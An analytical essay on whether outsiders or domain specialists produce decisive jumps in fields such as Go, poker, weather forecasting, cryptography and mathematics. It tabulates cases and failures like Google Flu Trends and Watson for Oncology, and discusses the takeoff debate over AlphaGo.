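Recovering the short vectors on the right from the long ones is easy in two dimensions but can take far too long in hundreds, so a user can publish a complicated description and keep a simple one secret. HAWK, a digital signature scheme, hides the ordinary grid in much this way. Academic cryptographers had designed it to resist quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard.

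HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic published an attack on 28 July 2026. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company says one researcher working with its Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack in 60 hours of model time, for about $100,000 in usage costs. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, which for a strength of 128 bits would cut an attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

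Many university groups could raise $100,000, so the attack itself did not require a budget advantage nearly as large as DeepMind's over its rivals in Go. But that figure excludes the cost of training Claude, which no university group could have paid. The attack also depended on insiders, who had designed HAWK and published its details and their reasons for thinking it was secure.

Anthropic's lattice results of 30 November came from an internal Claude model, which found one new attack and three results that support the security of some lattice systems. The Lean kernel checked the proofs, as it had for the Riemann hypothesis. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time. For a problem of size n = 1,024, a polynomial algorithm might take n³ = 2³⁰ steps, a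 quasi-polynomial one n^(log₂ n) = 2¹⁰⁰ and an exponential one 2ⁿ = 2¹⁰²⁴.

Lean could confirm the theorems, but human cryptographers had to work out how they affected systems in use. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards based on structured lattices. The group expected the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant systems.

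### When the laboratory employs the specialist

OpenAI and Anthropic were entrants in mathematics and cryptography, and their models are general, so by those two measures all five results are wins for outsiders. But Alpöge had been preparing for the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student, and is an insider by any reasonable definition of the domain. An insider, a general model and an entrant's computers produced the proof, which used human mathematics and probably a rival company's result.

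"Insider" still describes a person's background, but it no longer distinguishes the people who made these jumps from those who did not. In these cases, access to the strongest models distinguished them better than training did. Moshkovitz and Minzer knew at least as much about unique games as anyone, but OpenAI's model reached the result first. Alpöge, unlike most other number theorists, could use Anthropic's models and computing power from inside the company.

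The companies' records make this hard to check. The AlphaGo paper listed who had done what. DeepMind still publishes its researchers' names, according to Quanta Magazine, but Anthropic has begun to list Claude as an author, and since May OpenAI has signed its mathematical results only with the company's name. An OpenAI spokesperson said one such paper was "the result of work from everyone at OpenAI".

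## Counterexamples: poker, weather forecasting and outsiders who failed

Chess, Go, speech recognition, translation and protein structure prediction are famous partly because a general method won in each of them. A list of such cases can't show how often outsiders succeed, because it leaves out jumps that insiders made and attempts by outsiders that failed.

Looking only at successes can be misleading. Suppose 100 outside teams and 20 specialist teams each try to make a jump, and five outside teams and four specialist teams succeed. Outsiders made most of the nine jumps, but only 5 per cent of the outside teams succeeded, compared with 20 per cent of the specialist teams.

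The list also depends on who writes it. Sutton chose chess, Go, speech and vision. *DeepStack*, a 2017 paper by Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues on their poker program, lists backgammon, checkers, chess, the quiz show Jeopardy!, Atari video games and Go as games in which computers had overtaken human experts. Only chess and Go appear on both lists.

### Poker

In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, shares five public ones and can bet any amount up to a maximum. The game is comparable in size to Go, but neither player can see the other's cards. A player who bets only with strong cards reveals their strength by betting, so good players sometimes have to bluff.

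In 2008, Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta published counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that lets a program learn through self-play when to bluff. A very small game shows how. Ann and Bob each put one chip in the pot. Ann gets an ace or a queen with equal probability, and Bob always has a king. Ann always bets another chip with the ace. With the queen, she can either give up and lose one chip, or bluff by betting. When Ann bets, Bob can either fold and lose one chip, or call, in which case the player with the lower card loses two.

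At first the program has Ann bluff with half her queens and Bob call half her bets. After each round it calculates a regret for every possible action:

regret = what the action would earn − what the current mix of actions earns

1. In round one, a bluff earns 1 if Bob folds and −2 if he calls, or −0.5 on average. Giving up earns −1, and Ann's mix of the two earns −0.75. Her regret is therefore +0.25 for bluffing and −0.25 for giving up.
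2. The program now chooses actions in proportion to their total regret and ignores negative totals, so in round two Ann always bluffs. Bob's own regrets make him always call. A bluff now earns −2, while giving up would earn −1, so the regret is 0 for bluffing and +1 for giving up.
3. Ann's totals are now 0.25 for bluffing and 0.75 for giving up. In round three she bluffs with a quarter of her queens.

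The strategies keep changing, but their averages settle at Ann bluffing with a third of her queens and Bob calling two-thirds of her bets. A bluff then earns 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 2 = −1, the same as giving up, so Ann can't gain by changing her strategy, and neither can Bob. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. In longer games, the program also weights each regret by how likely the cards and the opponent are to lead to that decision if the player tries to reach it. The method is called "counterfactual" because of this hypothetical.

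Full no-limit poker is too large to solve in this way, so for years programs solved a simplified version that treated similar hands and bets as identical. In 2015 one such program, Carnegie Mellon's Claudico, lost to professionals by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Professionals consider a win rate of 50 thousandths sizeable, and a player who folded every hand would lose 750 thousandths.

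Alberta's DeepStack, which Bowling's group wrote with researchers in Prague, works out a new strategy each time it has to act. It looks a few actions ahead, and a neural network estimates the value of every possible hand beyond that point. The network learned from 11 million randomly generated situations, with no human games. Moravčík and colleagues proved a limit on how much a perfect opponent could gain against this method:

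exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

Here ε is the network's error, T is the number of rounds of regret minimisation, and k₁ and k₂ are constants for the game. Quadrupling the number of rounds would halve the second term but leave the first unchanged. The version that played people searched only a few bet sizes to save time, so the guarantee did not strictly cover it.

In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands of poker against DeepStack and lost by an average of 0.492 big blinds per hand. The result is less impressive because only 11 of them completed the 3,000 hands they were asked to play, and only the top three won prizes.

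Libratus, by Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown of Carnegie Mellon, faced a harder test in January 2017. Its opponents, Dong Kim, Jimmy Chou, Daniel McAulay and Jason Les, all specialised in the two-player game and had 20 days and 120,000 hands to look for weaknesses. Libratus finished 1,766,250 chips ahead, according to *In major AI win, Libratus beats four top poker pros*, or 14.7 chips per hand (147 thousandths of a 100-chip big blind). All four players lost, though Card Player put Kim's loss at only 85,649 chips. Libratus's result was 238 thousandths of a big blind per hand better than Claudico's in its defeat less than two years earlier.

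Insiders made this jump. Sandholm had been publishing on computer poker since at least 2007. In 2008 the Alberta group had beaten professionals at limit hold'em, where bets have a fixed size, and by 2015 it had essentially solved that game. Both groups worked mainly at universities, unlike the Go specialists who built AlphaGo at DeepMind. They also had enough computing power. DeepStack could play on a single graphics card, and Digital Trends reports that Libratus used about 25 million core-hours on a supercomputer, equivalent to one processor core running for about 2,850 years.

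Search, learning and self-play won at poker, which supports Sutton's claim about methods. But the people who applied them had spent about a decade on the game, which contradicts the popular account that such methods come from outsiders.

### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is harder to assign to either side. Since the 1950s, forecasters have used computers to solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), funded by European governments, runs a physics model that many consider the best in the world.

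Ryan Keisler, who came from outside meteorology, published *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* in 2022. His network uses the current state of the atmosphere and its state six hours ago to predict its state six hours ahead. Each prediction becomes input for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps and an early mistake affects everything after it. Keisler therefore trained the network to reduce its total error over as many as 12 steps (*WeatherBench 2*, 2023). On a coarse grid, with points about 110 kilometres apart at the equator, its accuracy was comparable to that of the American and European physics models.

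Technology companies soon produced finer forecasts. Huawei built Pangu-Weather, and DeepMind and Google built GraphCast, which could predict hundreds of variables ten days ahead in under a minute, according to *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022). Oriol Vinyals, who had helped to start neural machine translation, co-wrote the paper.

All three models learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. Meteorologists made it by combining decades of observations with short forecasts from a physics model, which filled in the atmosphere where nobody had measured it. The outsiders' training data therefore depended on the equations of physics and on decades of work by the specialists they were competing with, even though the networks did not contain those equations.

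ECMWF responded with its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that combines a graph neural network, the type Keisler had used, with a transformer. ECMWF put AIFS into daily operation alongside the physics model in February 2025. In July it added an ensemble of 51 slightly varied forecasts, which shows the range of likely outcomes. According to ECMWF (2025), an AIFS forecast uses about a thousandth of the energy of a forecast from the physics model.

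The new model is usually more accurate too. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that its medium-range forecasts, up to 15 days ahead, typically have errors 5 to 15 per cent lower than the physics model's. For rain and snow, it gives half a day to a day of extra warning. By comparison, the physics model's best single upgrade since 2011, measured by its ensemble forecasts of the upper air, improved scores by several per cent. AIFS also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones better, but tends to underestimate their strength.

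ECMWF's advisers found AIFS better for wind, especially over Europe and flat land, but an outside test gave a different result. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared the two ensembles' wind forecasts with measurements from 9,246 weather stations between July and November 2025. The physics ensemble was clearly better at every range. Statistically correcting both sets of forecasts narrowed the gap, which was then mostly significant only for the first few days. Resolution may explain part of the disagreement. AIFS has grid points about 31 kilometres apart, compared with 9 kilometres for the physics model, and a coarser grid misses hills and coastlines that affect the wind at a particular station.

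AIFS still needs the physics system to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, which is the starting point for its forecasts. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that when ECMWF changed how it makes this estimate in 2026, the first version of AIFS had temperature errors up to 20 per cent larger. The team had to train the second version on data from the new system.

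This dependence may not last. In November 2026, ECMWF described a prototype that learns and forecasts directly from observations, without ERA5 or a starting estimate from the physics system (*From observations to forecasts*, 2026). A month later, *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) reported that an experimental version of AIFS had matched the physics ensemble at forecasting two to six weeks ahead.

The change in method is large but not yet a decisive jump, because the physics model remains competitive and ECMWF says it wants to combine the two approaches. Outsiders used the insiders' data to show that learned forecasts could work. The insiders then took about three years to put a similar model into service, and it is now about as accurate as several rivals.

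### Google Flu Trends

Google also entered public health with a general method and an enormous amount of data. Google Flu Trends was meant to use people's searches to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already collected these figures, but its reports usually lagged by about two weeks.

Google's engineers searched 50 million search terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 flu data points from the CDC. If a meaningless term has a one-in-a-million chance of fitting well, about 50 will match by luck. Others match because they share a season with flu, such as searches about high-school basketball, which the engineers removed by hand. But they could not easily spot every such term, and the system missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual winter pattern.

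Google revised the system that year, but its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Flu Trends was predicting more than twice as many flu visits as the CDC. *The Parable of Google Flu*, an analysis published in *Science* the following year, called the errors "largely avoidable".

The analysis compared Flu Trends with a simple statistical forecast based on the CDC's older figures. Flu Trends had a mean error of 0.486, the simple forecast 0.311, and a combination of the two 0.232. The searches contained useful information, but they worked better as a supplement to the specialists' data than as a substitute for it, which is how Google had used them. Google could also have used standard time-series methods to find that one week's error helped to predict the next.

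Google's lack of public health knowledge explains only part of the failure. Google kept changing its search engine, and in 2012 it began to suggest possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". This probably led to more searches about flu, whether or not more people had it. Google knew more about these changes than any epidemiologist, but it built its flu model on the assumption that a given level of searching always meant the same amount of illness.

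### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson beat the champion Ken Jennings at Jeopardy! in 2011. The next day, IBM advertised that it was already exploring uses in health care, law and finance (Lohr, 2021, *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson*). Its best-known medical product, Watson for Oncology, was meant to read a patient's records and the medical literature and recommend a cancer treatment. One sales representative promised that it could find "even new approaches".

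The product worked very differently. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, found that all the product's recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, who entered the treatments they preferred for each kind of patient. The system searched the literature for supporting studies but did not learn from whether patients lived or died. After nearly six years of work, it covered seven types of cancer.

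Most studies of Watson measured how often it agreed with doctors. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine of them, with 2,463 patients. Watson rated the doctors' choice "recommended", its top category, in 53 per cent of cases. In the eight studies that allowed a looser comparison, it rated the doctors' choice either "recommended" or "for consideration" in 82 per cent. A Danish hospital found agreement of only about 33 per cent and decided not to buy the system. Its doctors complained that Watson relied too heavily on American studies.

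High agreement would have shown that Watson could repeat existing practice, but not that it helped patients. Repeating existing practice can still be useful where there are no specialists, and one hospital in Mongolia without any oncologists followed Watson's advice nearly every time. But by 2017 IBM had not completed a study of Watson's effect on patients.

In 2018 STAT also reported on internal IBM documents that listed "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". The main explanation in the documents was that Watson had been trained on a small number of invented cases, according to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the recommendations came up in testing and that no actual patient had received them (Advisory Board, 2018).

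IBM had excellent domain insiders, so a lack of medical expertise can't explain the failure. But it lacked data on what happened to large numbers of similar patients. Lynda Chin led a separate Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, which spent $60 million before giving up. She told STAT that even 10,000 lung cancer patients was not a very big number, and that IBM had no network of hospitals to supply more. Her team also struggled to make the system read medical records, which were full of abbreviations and mistakes.

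Watson for Oncology is therefore an example of an outsider failing, but not of a general method failing. It relied on doctors' preferences entered by hand, which made it more like the expert systems of the 1980s than like AlphaFold, and Sutton would probably have predicted its difficulties.

### What happens to the count

These four cases include one jump by insiders, one partial success that outsiders started and insiders joined, and two failures by large companies new to the field. They weaken any forecast that relies on outsiders' past victories, but they don't provide a better estimate of how often outsiders succeed. Google Flu Trends and Watson are well known because they failed publicly, and most unsuccessful projects leave no record. A fair count would need a list of attempts compiled before the results were known, such as the register of groups entering CASP.

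Even with a complete list of cases, the tally would depend on how the question is defined, as it did for the hypothetical cuneiform team. Watson counts against outsiders if the question is about where the developers worked, and against domain-specific methods if it is about the techniques they used.

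## What the cases have in common and what explains the jumps

The table below applies the four questions to each case, with one row for every change of leading method. O stands for outsiders, I for insiders, M for a mixture and a question mark for an unknown background. A method's letter depends on where its new ingredient came from. The researchers' letter depends on what they had worked on before the project, and the employer's on whether it was already established in the domain. In mathematics and cryptography, a proof or an attack doesn't replace an earlier system, so the rows for those fields are three results from 2026.

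| Case | New ingredient | Leading researchers | Employer | Resources compared with the field | Size of jump | Benchmark and shared data beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: Deep Blue, 1997 | Faster alpha-beta search, from computer chess (I) | Chip designer and chess programmer (M) | IBM (O) | Far more | Not measured | Ratings; no data needed |
| Chess: AlphaZero, 2017 | Self-play with a neural network, from Go (O) | Go and AI researchers (O) | DeepMind (O) | Far more | About 1 year | Ratings; no data needed |
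| Go: tree search, from 2006 | Random simulation, from physics and machine learning (O) | Go programmer and newcomers (M) | Universities and institutes, some new to Go (M) | Similar | Nine ranks in about six years | Server ranks; no data needed |
| Go: AlphaGo, 2015–16 | Neural networks, from image recognition (O) | Computer-Go specialists (I) | DeepMind (O) | Far more | 3 to 4 years | Server ranks; recorded games |
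| Speech: statistical models, from 1972 | Information theory (O) | Information theorists and a physicist (O) | IBM (I) | More | Gradual | Little before 1986 |
| Speech: deep networks, 2009–12 | Neural networks, from machine learning (O) | Toronto students and Microsoft veterans (M) | Microsoft (I) | Similar | Under 8 years | Public tests and recordings |
| Translation: statistical, from 1987 | Noisy-channel formula, from speech (O) | Speech researchers, then translation specialists (M) | IBM, then universities and Google (M) | More | Gradual | Parliamentary records; tests only from 1992 |
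| Translation: neural, 2014–16 | Neural networks, from machine learning (O) | AI researchers and translation specialists (M) | Google and Edinburgh (I) | More | 60 per cent of the gap to human translators | Yearly contest; translated texts |
| Translation: general language models, 2024–25 | Transformer, first tested on translation (M) | General AI researchers (O) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (M) | Far more | Not measured | Yearly contest; web text |
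| Proteins: AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Attention, with protein geometry (M) | Protein modeller and AI researchers (M) | DeepMind (O) | More | At least 5 to 6 years, by a rival's estimate | CASP; Protein Data Bank |
| Mathematics: Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | General model, with a specialist's plan (M) | Number theorist (I) | Anthropic (O) | Far more | About 9 years, by forecasts | Exact statement; Mathlib |
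| Mathematics: Unique Games, 2026 | General model (O) | ? | OpenAI (O) | Far more | No trend to compare | Exact statement; published papers |
| Cryptography: HAWK, 2026 | General model (O) | ? | Anthropic (O) | Far more, counting the model's training | No trend to compare | Published design |
| Poker, 2017 | Regret minimisation, from computer poker (I) | Computer-poker specialists (I) | Universities (I) | Similar | Not measured in years | Matches with professionals; no data needed |
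| Weather, from 2022 | Neural networks, from machine learning (O) | Newcomers, then meteorologists (M) | Technology companies, then ECMWF (M) | Varied | Errors 5 to 15 per cent lower; not yet decisive | Physics forecasts; ERA5 |
| Google Flu Trends | Matching of search terms (O) | Google engineers (O) | Google (O) | Far more data | None | CDC figures |
| Watson for Oncology | Doctors' preferences, entered by hand (I) | IBM engineers and cancer doctors (M) | IBM (O) | More | None | No data on outcomes |

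### Three counts

Without the two failures at the bottom, fifteen rows remain.

| Counted by | Outsiders | Mixed | Insiders | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the method | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Employer | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Leading researchers | 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The popular account, that decisive jumps come from outsiders, looks right about where the methods came from. It looks doubtful about the employers and wrong about the people, since the most common kind of team included both insiders and outsiders, and insiders did as well as outsiders.

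AlphaZero is the only case that outsiders won on all three counts, and its jump of about a year is the smallest of those the table measures in years. The Unique Games proof and the HAWK attack might also qualify if the people behind them turn out to have had no background in those problems. Poker is the only case that insiders won on all three counts.

Several of these letters could change depending on how the domain is defined or when experience is counted. AlphaZero's leading researchers were new to chess, but they were insiders if the domain is board games. John Jumper is an insider if AlphaFold's domain is protein modelling, and a neighbour if it is structure prediction. Most of Jelinek's group at IBM were newcomers to speech in 1972, but not by 1984. Counting people's experience at the time of the jump and treating board games as one domain would leave outsiders with only one of their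 three wins, the general language models that now lead in translation.

The employer count has a different weakness. Four unusually well-funded companies, IBM, DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, account for all seven wins by entrants, and DeepMind alone has three. We can therefore infer little from the count about an ordinary newcomer's chances.

The last column of the large table varies least. In thirteen of the fifteen rows, the winners started with an agreed test or an exact goal, along with public data, published work or a game that could generate its own data. The exceptions are IBM's two early projects, in speech and translation, which began years before their fields had regular common tests. Specialists had built most of these tests and datasets. A good benchmark doesn't guarantee success, since Google Flu Trends had the CDC's figures to aim at and still failed. Benchmarks also make jumps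 easier to see, so a list of famous jumps will contain few from fields without benchmarks.

### A better general method

The simplest explanation is that the new method was better. Testing this requires running both methods on the same data and similar machines. Microsoft came closest when it trained its old and new speech recognisers on the same recordings, and the new one, a neural network, clearly performed better.

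Deep Blue fits this explanation worst, because it used the same kind of search and handwritten evaluation as its rivals.

A better method can explain why the old approach lost without explaining who replaced it. Monte Carlo tree search was public years before AlphaGo, as was the transformer before AlphaFold 2, so computer-Go programmers and structural biologists could read the same papers as DeepMind. In poker, the specialists invented the winning method.

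The more general method may also need more data before it outperforms a specialized one. Baidu's Deep Speech, for example, overtook the speech specialists' design only after training on far more recordings. In such cases it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the method and how much from the money spent on data.

### Computation, staff and the argument about Go

In all seven rows where entrants won, they brought more resources than the field already had. The three jumps made with roughly the field's usual resources (tree search in Go, deep networks in speech, and poker) came from universities or an established company.

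AlphaGo fits best, because it had far more people and hardware behind it than any earlier Go program. Brundage found the effort closer to that behind Deep Blue and Watson than to anything else in computer Go. He thought the achievement would have been much stronger evidence about general AI if DeepMind had simply applied its existing Atari program to Go and got the same result. Speech recognition in 2009–12 fits worst, because the neural network beat the old method with no more data.

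AlphaGo's resources also matter in what AI safety researchers call the takeoff debate, over whether AI will pass human ability gradually or in a sudden jump. In a 2021 online conversation, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over what AlphaGo shows. Christiano, who expects gradual progress, said Go programs could improve so fast because "there was extremely little investment in playing better go." When a large company enters a neglected field, it does many years' worth of work at once. If many companies are competing there, they have already made the easy improvements, and a newcomer can't get far ahead.

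Christiano also tried to measure the jump. Go programs had improved by about one stone, or amateur rank, a year since 1980. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, roughly four years earlier, so it was about on trend. But AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught version of 2017, was some 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 programs. At an earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that makes

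3,200 / 200 − 5 = 11 years ahead of trend

Christiano subtracted at least two years for faster hardware during play, and some more because games between versions of the same program exaggerate rating differences, which left seven to nine years. He had started the conversation at five or six years and later settled on about ten. Ten years is the smallest jump that AI Impacts counts as a discontinuity, so by his figures the AlphaGo programs together come close to being one.

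Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden jump, first questioned the measure. He argued that someone looking back could have chosen stones as the unit because they made the curve look smooth, and he considered the step from strong amateur to top professional in four years enormous. Christiano replied that a stone was only his name for a fixed Elo difference, and that the graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

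Yudkowsky's other reply is harder to answer. Christiano's view depends on investors noticing an opportunity early and funding it steadily, and Yudkowsky didn't believe they do. His example was Evergrande, a Chinese property company whose troubles he had read about weeks before share prices dropped sharply. If stock markets react late, he argued, investment in AI is even less likely to arrive on time. Go fits his argument too, since it was a famous unsolved problem and Google and Facebook could have paid for a serious attempt well before 2014.

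Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Yudkowsky's further argument that AlphaGo contained "a very small amount of innovation relative to previous AI technology" yet broke the trend in playing strength. A system can therefore have nearly all of its successor's parts without having nearly all of its ability. The page also suggests testing this by finding out how strong DeepMind's discarded attempts were. If the second-best design was almost as good, only people outside the company saw a jump. DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo without one or both of its networks suggest fairly large steps in strength, but they measured a finished system with parts removed, not DeepMind's discarded attempts.

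Forecasts from before the match favour Christiano. According to Brundage, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early. Michael Bowling, who led the poker work at Alberta, said in 2015 that it would take five years at most. A year or so before AlphaGo's win, a group of game-AI experts generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or somebody else could speed up progress in Go. But Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best programs, thought it would take another decade. So the effect of money on Go was at least partly predictable, though its timing wasn't.

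The low-investment argument implies that jumps should be smaller in fields where companies already spend heavily. Speech recognition and translation fit this, since both had obvious commercial value and their early jumps took more than a decade, though nobody has measured those jumps on the same scale as Go. Protein structure fits Christiano's argument less well, because it was valuable to rich drug companies, yet they left it to a few hundred academics.

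The Riemann hypothesis is also a difficult case, because mathematicians had worked on it for more than 160 years and the companies that build general models were already spending enormous sums. A steady rise in general ability can still lead to a sudden solution to a particular problem, because a proof is either complete or it isn't. The 2026 proofs settle less of the dispute than their fame suggests, since both sides can accept this explanation.

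### Work that academics kept apart

DeepMind's AlphaFold team is the best example of an organisation that pooled scattered work. Some academic groups might have rivalled the first version of AlphaFold by combining their programs, but they were competitors and kept their work largely secret.

Tree search in Go fits this explanation worst. Its inventors worked for different institutions and some of their programs competed, but they picked up one another's ideas within months, without one institution having to hire them all.

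Pooling usually comes with money, so its effect is hard to isolate. But the Go researchers exchanged ideas freely with little money and still made a jump. Pooling may therefore matter most where rivalry keeps people from sharing, as it did between the protein contests.

### Specialists' attachment to their own methods

Perhaps specialists could have made the jumps but would not set aside their domain knowledge. This explanation best fits speech recognition in the 1970s and 1980s, because the field took more than a decade to accept IBM's statistical approach. Poker is the weakest fit, because poker specialists invented the general method and adopted it themselves.

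This explanation fits recent cases less well. Chess programmers and ECMWF's forecasters each took only about three years to adopt what newcomers had shown to work. Some of the older resistance may also have been reasonable. When most speech researchers passed over neural networks around 1990, computers were far slower and training recordings much scarcer, so neural networks may have been a bad choice for their next projects even though they were right in the long run.

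Studies of other sciences have larger samples. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. It compares 3,076 small research areas in which they had worked with 31,142 similar areas whose leading scientist was still alive. After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison areas, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent.

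The new papers came mostly from people who had published little or nothing in the area before, and seldom from the dead scientist's direct rivals. They were also unusually influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators among the most cited 1 per cent rose by an estimated 38 per cent. These newcomers worked on the area's main questions but cited newer work from elsewhere.

The leading scientists had rarely blocked anybody directly. Only three of the 452 had sat on a grant panel in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think newcomers preferred not to challenge a dominant figure. If they are right, the usual explanation based on attachment is incomplete, because the obstacle is partly outsiders' reluctance to enter.

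DeepMind had much less reason for such reluctance, because it paid for its own research and CASP judged its predictions blind. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences. The newcomers they studied were mostly trained biomedical researchers who moved to a nearby topic, so they are more like Jumper than like a laboratory that worked on games.

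*Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2010) directly tested whether distance from a field helps people solve its problems. It studied InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solving scientific problems, most of which their own laboratories had failed to solve. Companies posted 166 problems to a network that grew to about 80,000 people and found acceptable answers to 49.

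Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed people who had submitted solutions and got 320 usable replies, 39 of them from winners. Each person rated the problem from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). Each step away from the person's own field raised the odds of winning by 3.3 per cent (standard error 1.7). The effect is small and only just distinguishable from zero, and it weakened when they left out solutions by teams. Almost three-quarters of the winners had built on solutions that they or others already had, so winners working outside their own field rarely started from nothing.

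Insiders had already failed at most of these problems, so the comparison favours outsiders. The winners spent an average of 112 hours on their solutions, and over 90 per cent worked alone. AlphaFold is a poor match because it took a large team years of work. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 are a better match, because its model tried many well-defined problems on which specialists were stuck. But a model trained on a field's papers isn't distant from that field in the way a physicist is from chemistry.

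*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) covers a far larger sample of about 19.9 million biomedical papers, 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million American patents. Shi and Evans built a statistical model of which topics and which cited journals usually go together, and scored each paper by how unlikely its combination was. They also measured "expeditions", in which researchers publish for an audience far from their usual one.

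About 35 per cent of the most surprising expeditions in biomedicine were hits, meaning they were among the 10 per cent most cited papers of their year. That is 3.5 times the rate for a random paper. Mixed teams and people with varied careers also did better than average, but by less. On the face of it, this favours pure outsiders over the mixed teams that made most of the AI jumps.

There are good reasons to doubt that reading. The papers Shi and Evans studied were all published, so their success rate leaves out expeditions that failed before publication, and they say they have not shown that expeditions cause success. They also measured success by citations, which reflect attention, whereas a decisive jump has to beat the old method on a test. Their patent results are probably the closest to AI systems, and there they found no significant link between expeditions and hits. They suggest that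 inventors cross between fields so often that doing so no longer marks anything unusual. Machine-learning researchers also move between fields. Andrew Senior went from speech to proteins, and Oriol Vinyals worked on translation before weather.

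## Forecasting who will produce the next jump

Entrants employed the winners in seven of the fifteen jumps counted above. That share, like the list of famous cases, leaves out the entrants who tried and failed, so it doesn't mean that a company entering a new field has nearly an even chance of making a jump there.

### Shares and chances

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters to a forecaster. Over twenty years, 200 entrants and 50 incumbent groups try to make a jump in some domain, and ten succeed.

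| Kind of team (invented numbers) | Teams | Jumps | Share of all jumps | Jumps per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded entrants | 24 | 6 | 60% | 25% |
| Other entrants | 176 | 1 | 10% | 0.6% |
| Incumbents | 50 | 3 | 30% | 6% |

Entrants made 70 per cent of the jumps, but only 3.5 per cent of entrants (7 of 200) made one, compared with 6 per cent of incumbents. The 24 well-funded entrants made nearly all of the entrants' jumps.

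In a domain with five incumbents and four ordinary entrants, if the old rates hold, the expected number of jumps is 5 × 0.06 = 0.30 from the incumbents and 4 × 0.0057 = 0.02 from the entrants. If a jump comes, the chance that an entrant made it is therefore about 7 per cent (0.02 out of 0.32), a tenth of the historical share. If one well-funded entrant then joins, it adds 0.25 expected jumps and raises the entrants' chance to about 48 per cent. In this example, knowing who has entered improves the forecast far more than knowing the historical share.

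No one has team counts for real domains, even for the four well-funded companies behind the seven wins. The number of domains matters too. AI Impacts considered the argument that more discontinuities in AI are likely because AlphaZero was one. The group had not checked whether AlphaZero was a discontinuity, but it pointed out that a single case, among recent progress on many fronts, would give little reason to expect a jump in any other particular place.

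### How forecasters did on Go and proteins

Of the Go forecasts described earlier, Hiroshi Yamashita's extrapolation from 2011 was one year off, Michael Bowling's limit of five years held easily, and Rémi Coulom's estimate of ten years was much too long. Yamashita was a little lucky, because progress slowed after 2011. Brundage thinks a forecaster who redid the calculation a year before AlphaGo would probably have predicted a later date, though not one ten years away.

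Anders Kierulf, who makes the Go software SmartGo, was also surprised. In mid-January 2016 he encouraged podcast listeners to learn Go before computers conquered it. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui three months earlier, but DeepMind was keeping the result private until its paper appeared. In *Google's AlphaGo Beats Professional Go Player*, Kierulf (2016) admits he had expected such a win to be at least five years away, and more likely ten. He was right that tree search was essential, but he overestimated how many Go-specific methods a program would need.

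Brundage made his own forecast the day before the Lee Sedol match. DeepMind had published AlphaGo's rating on different numbers of graphics processors, at two seconds a move. Brundage extrapolated from those ratings to roughly five minutes a move and got a rating of about 3,500, close to Lee's. He also gave weight to Demis Hassabis's apparent confidence, because Hassabis knew how the current program did against the October version. AlphaGo won 4–1. The result doesn't confirm his extrapolation, because DeepMind had improved the program as well as giving it more time.

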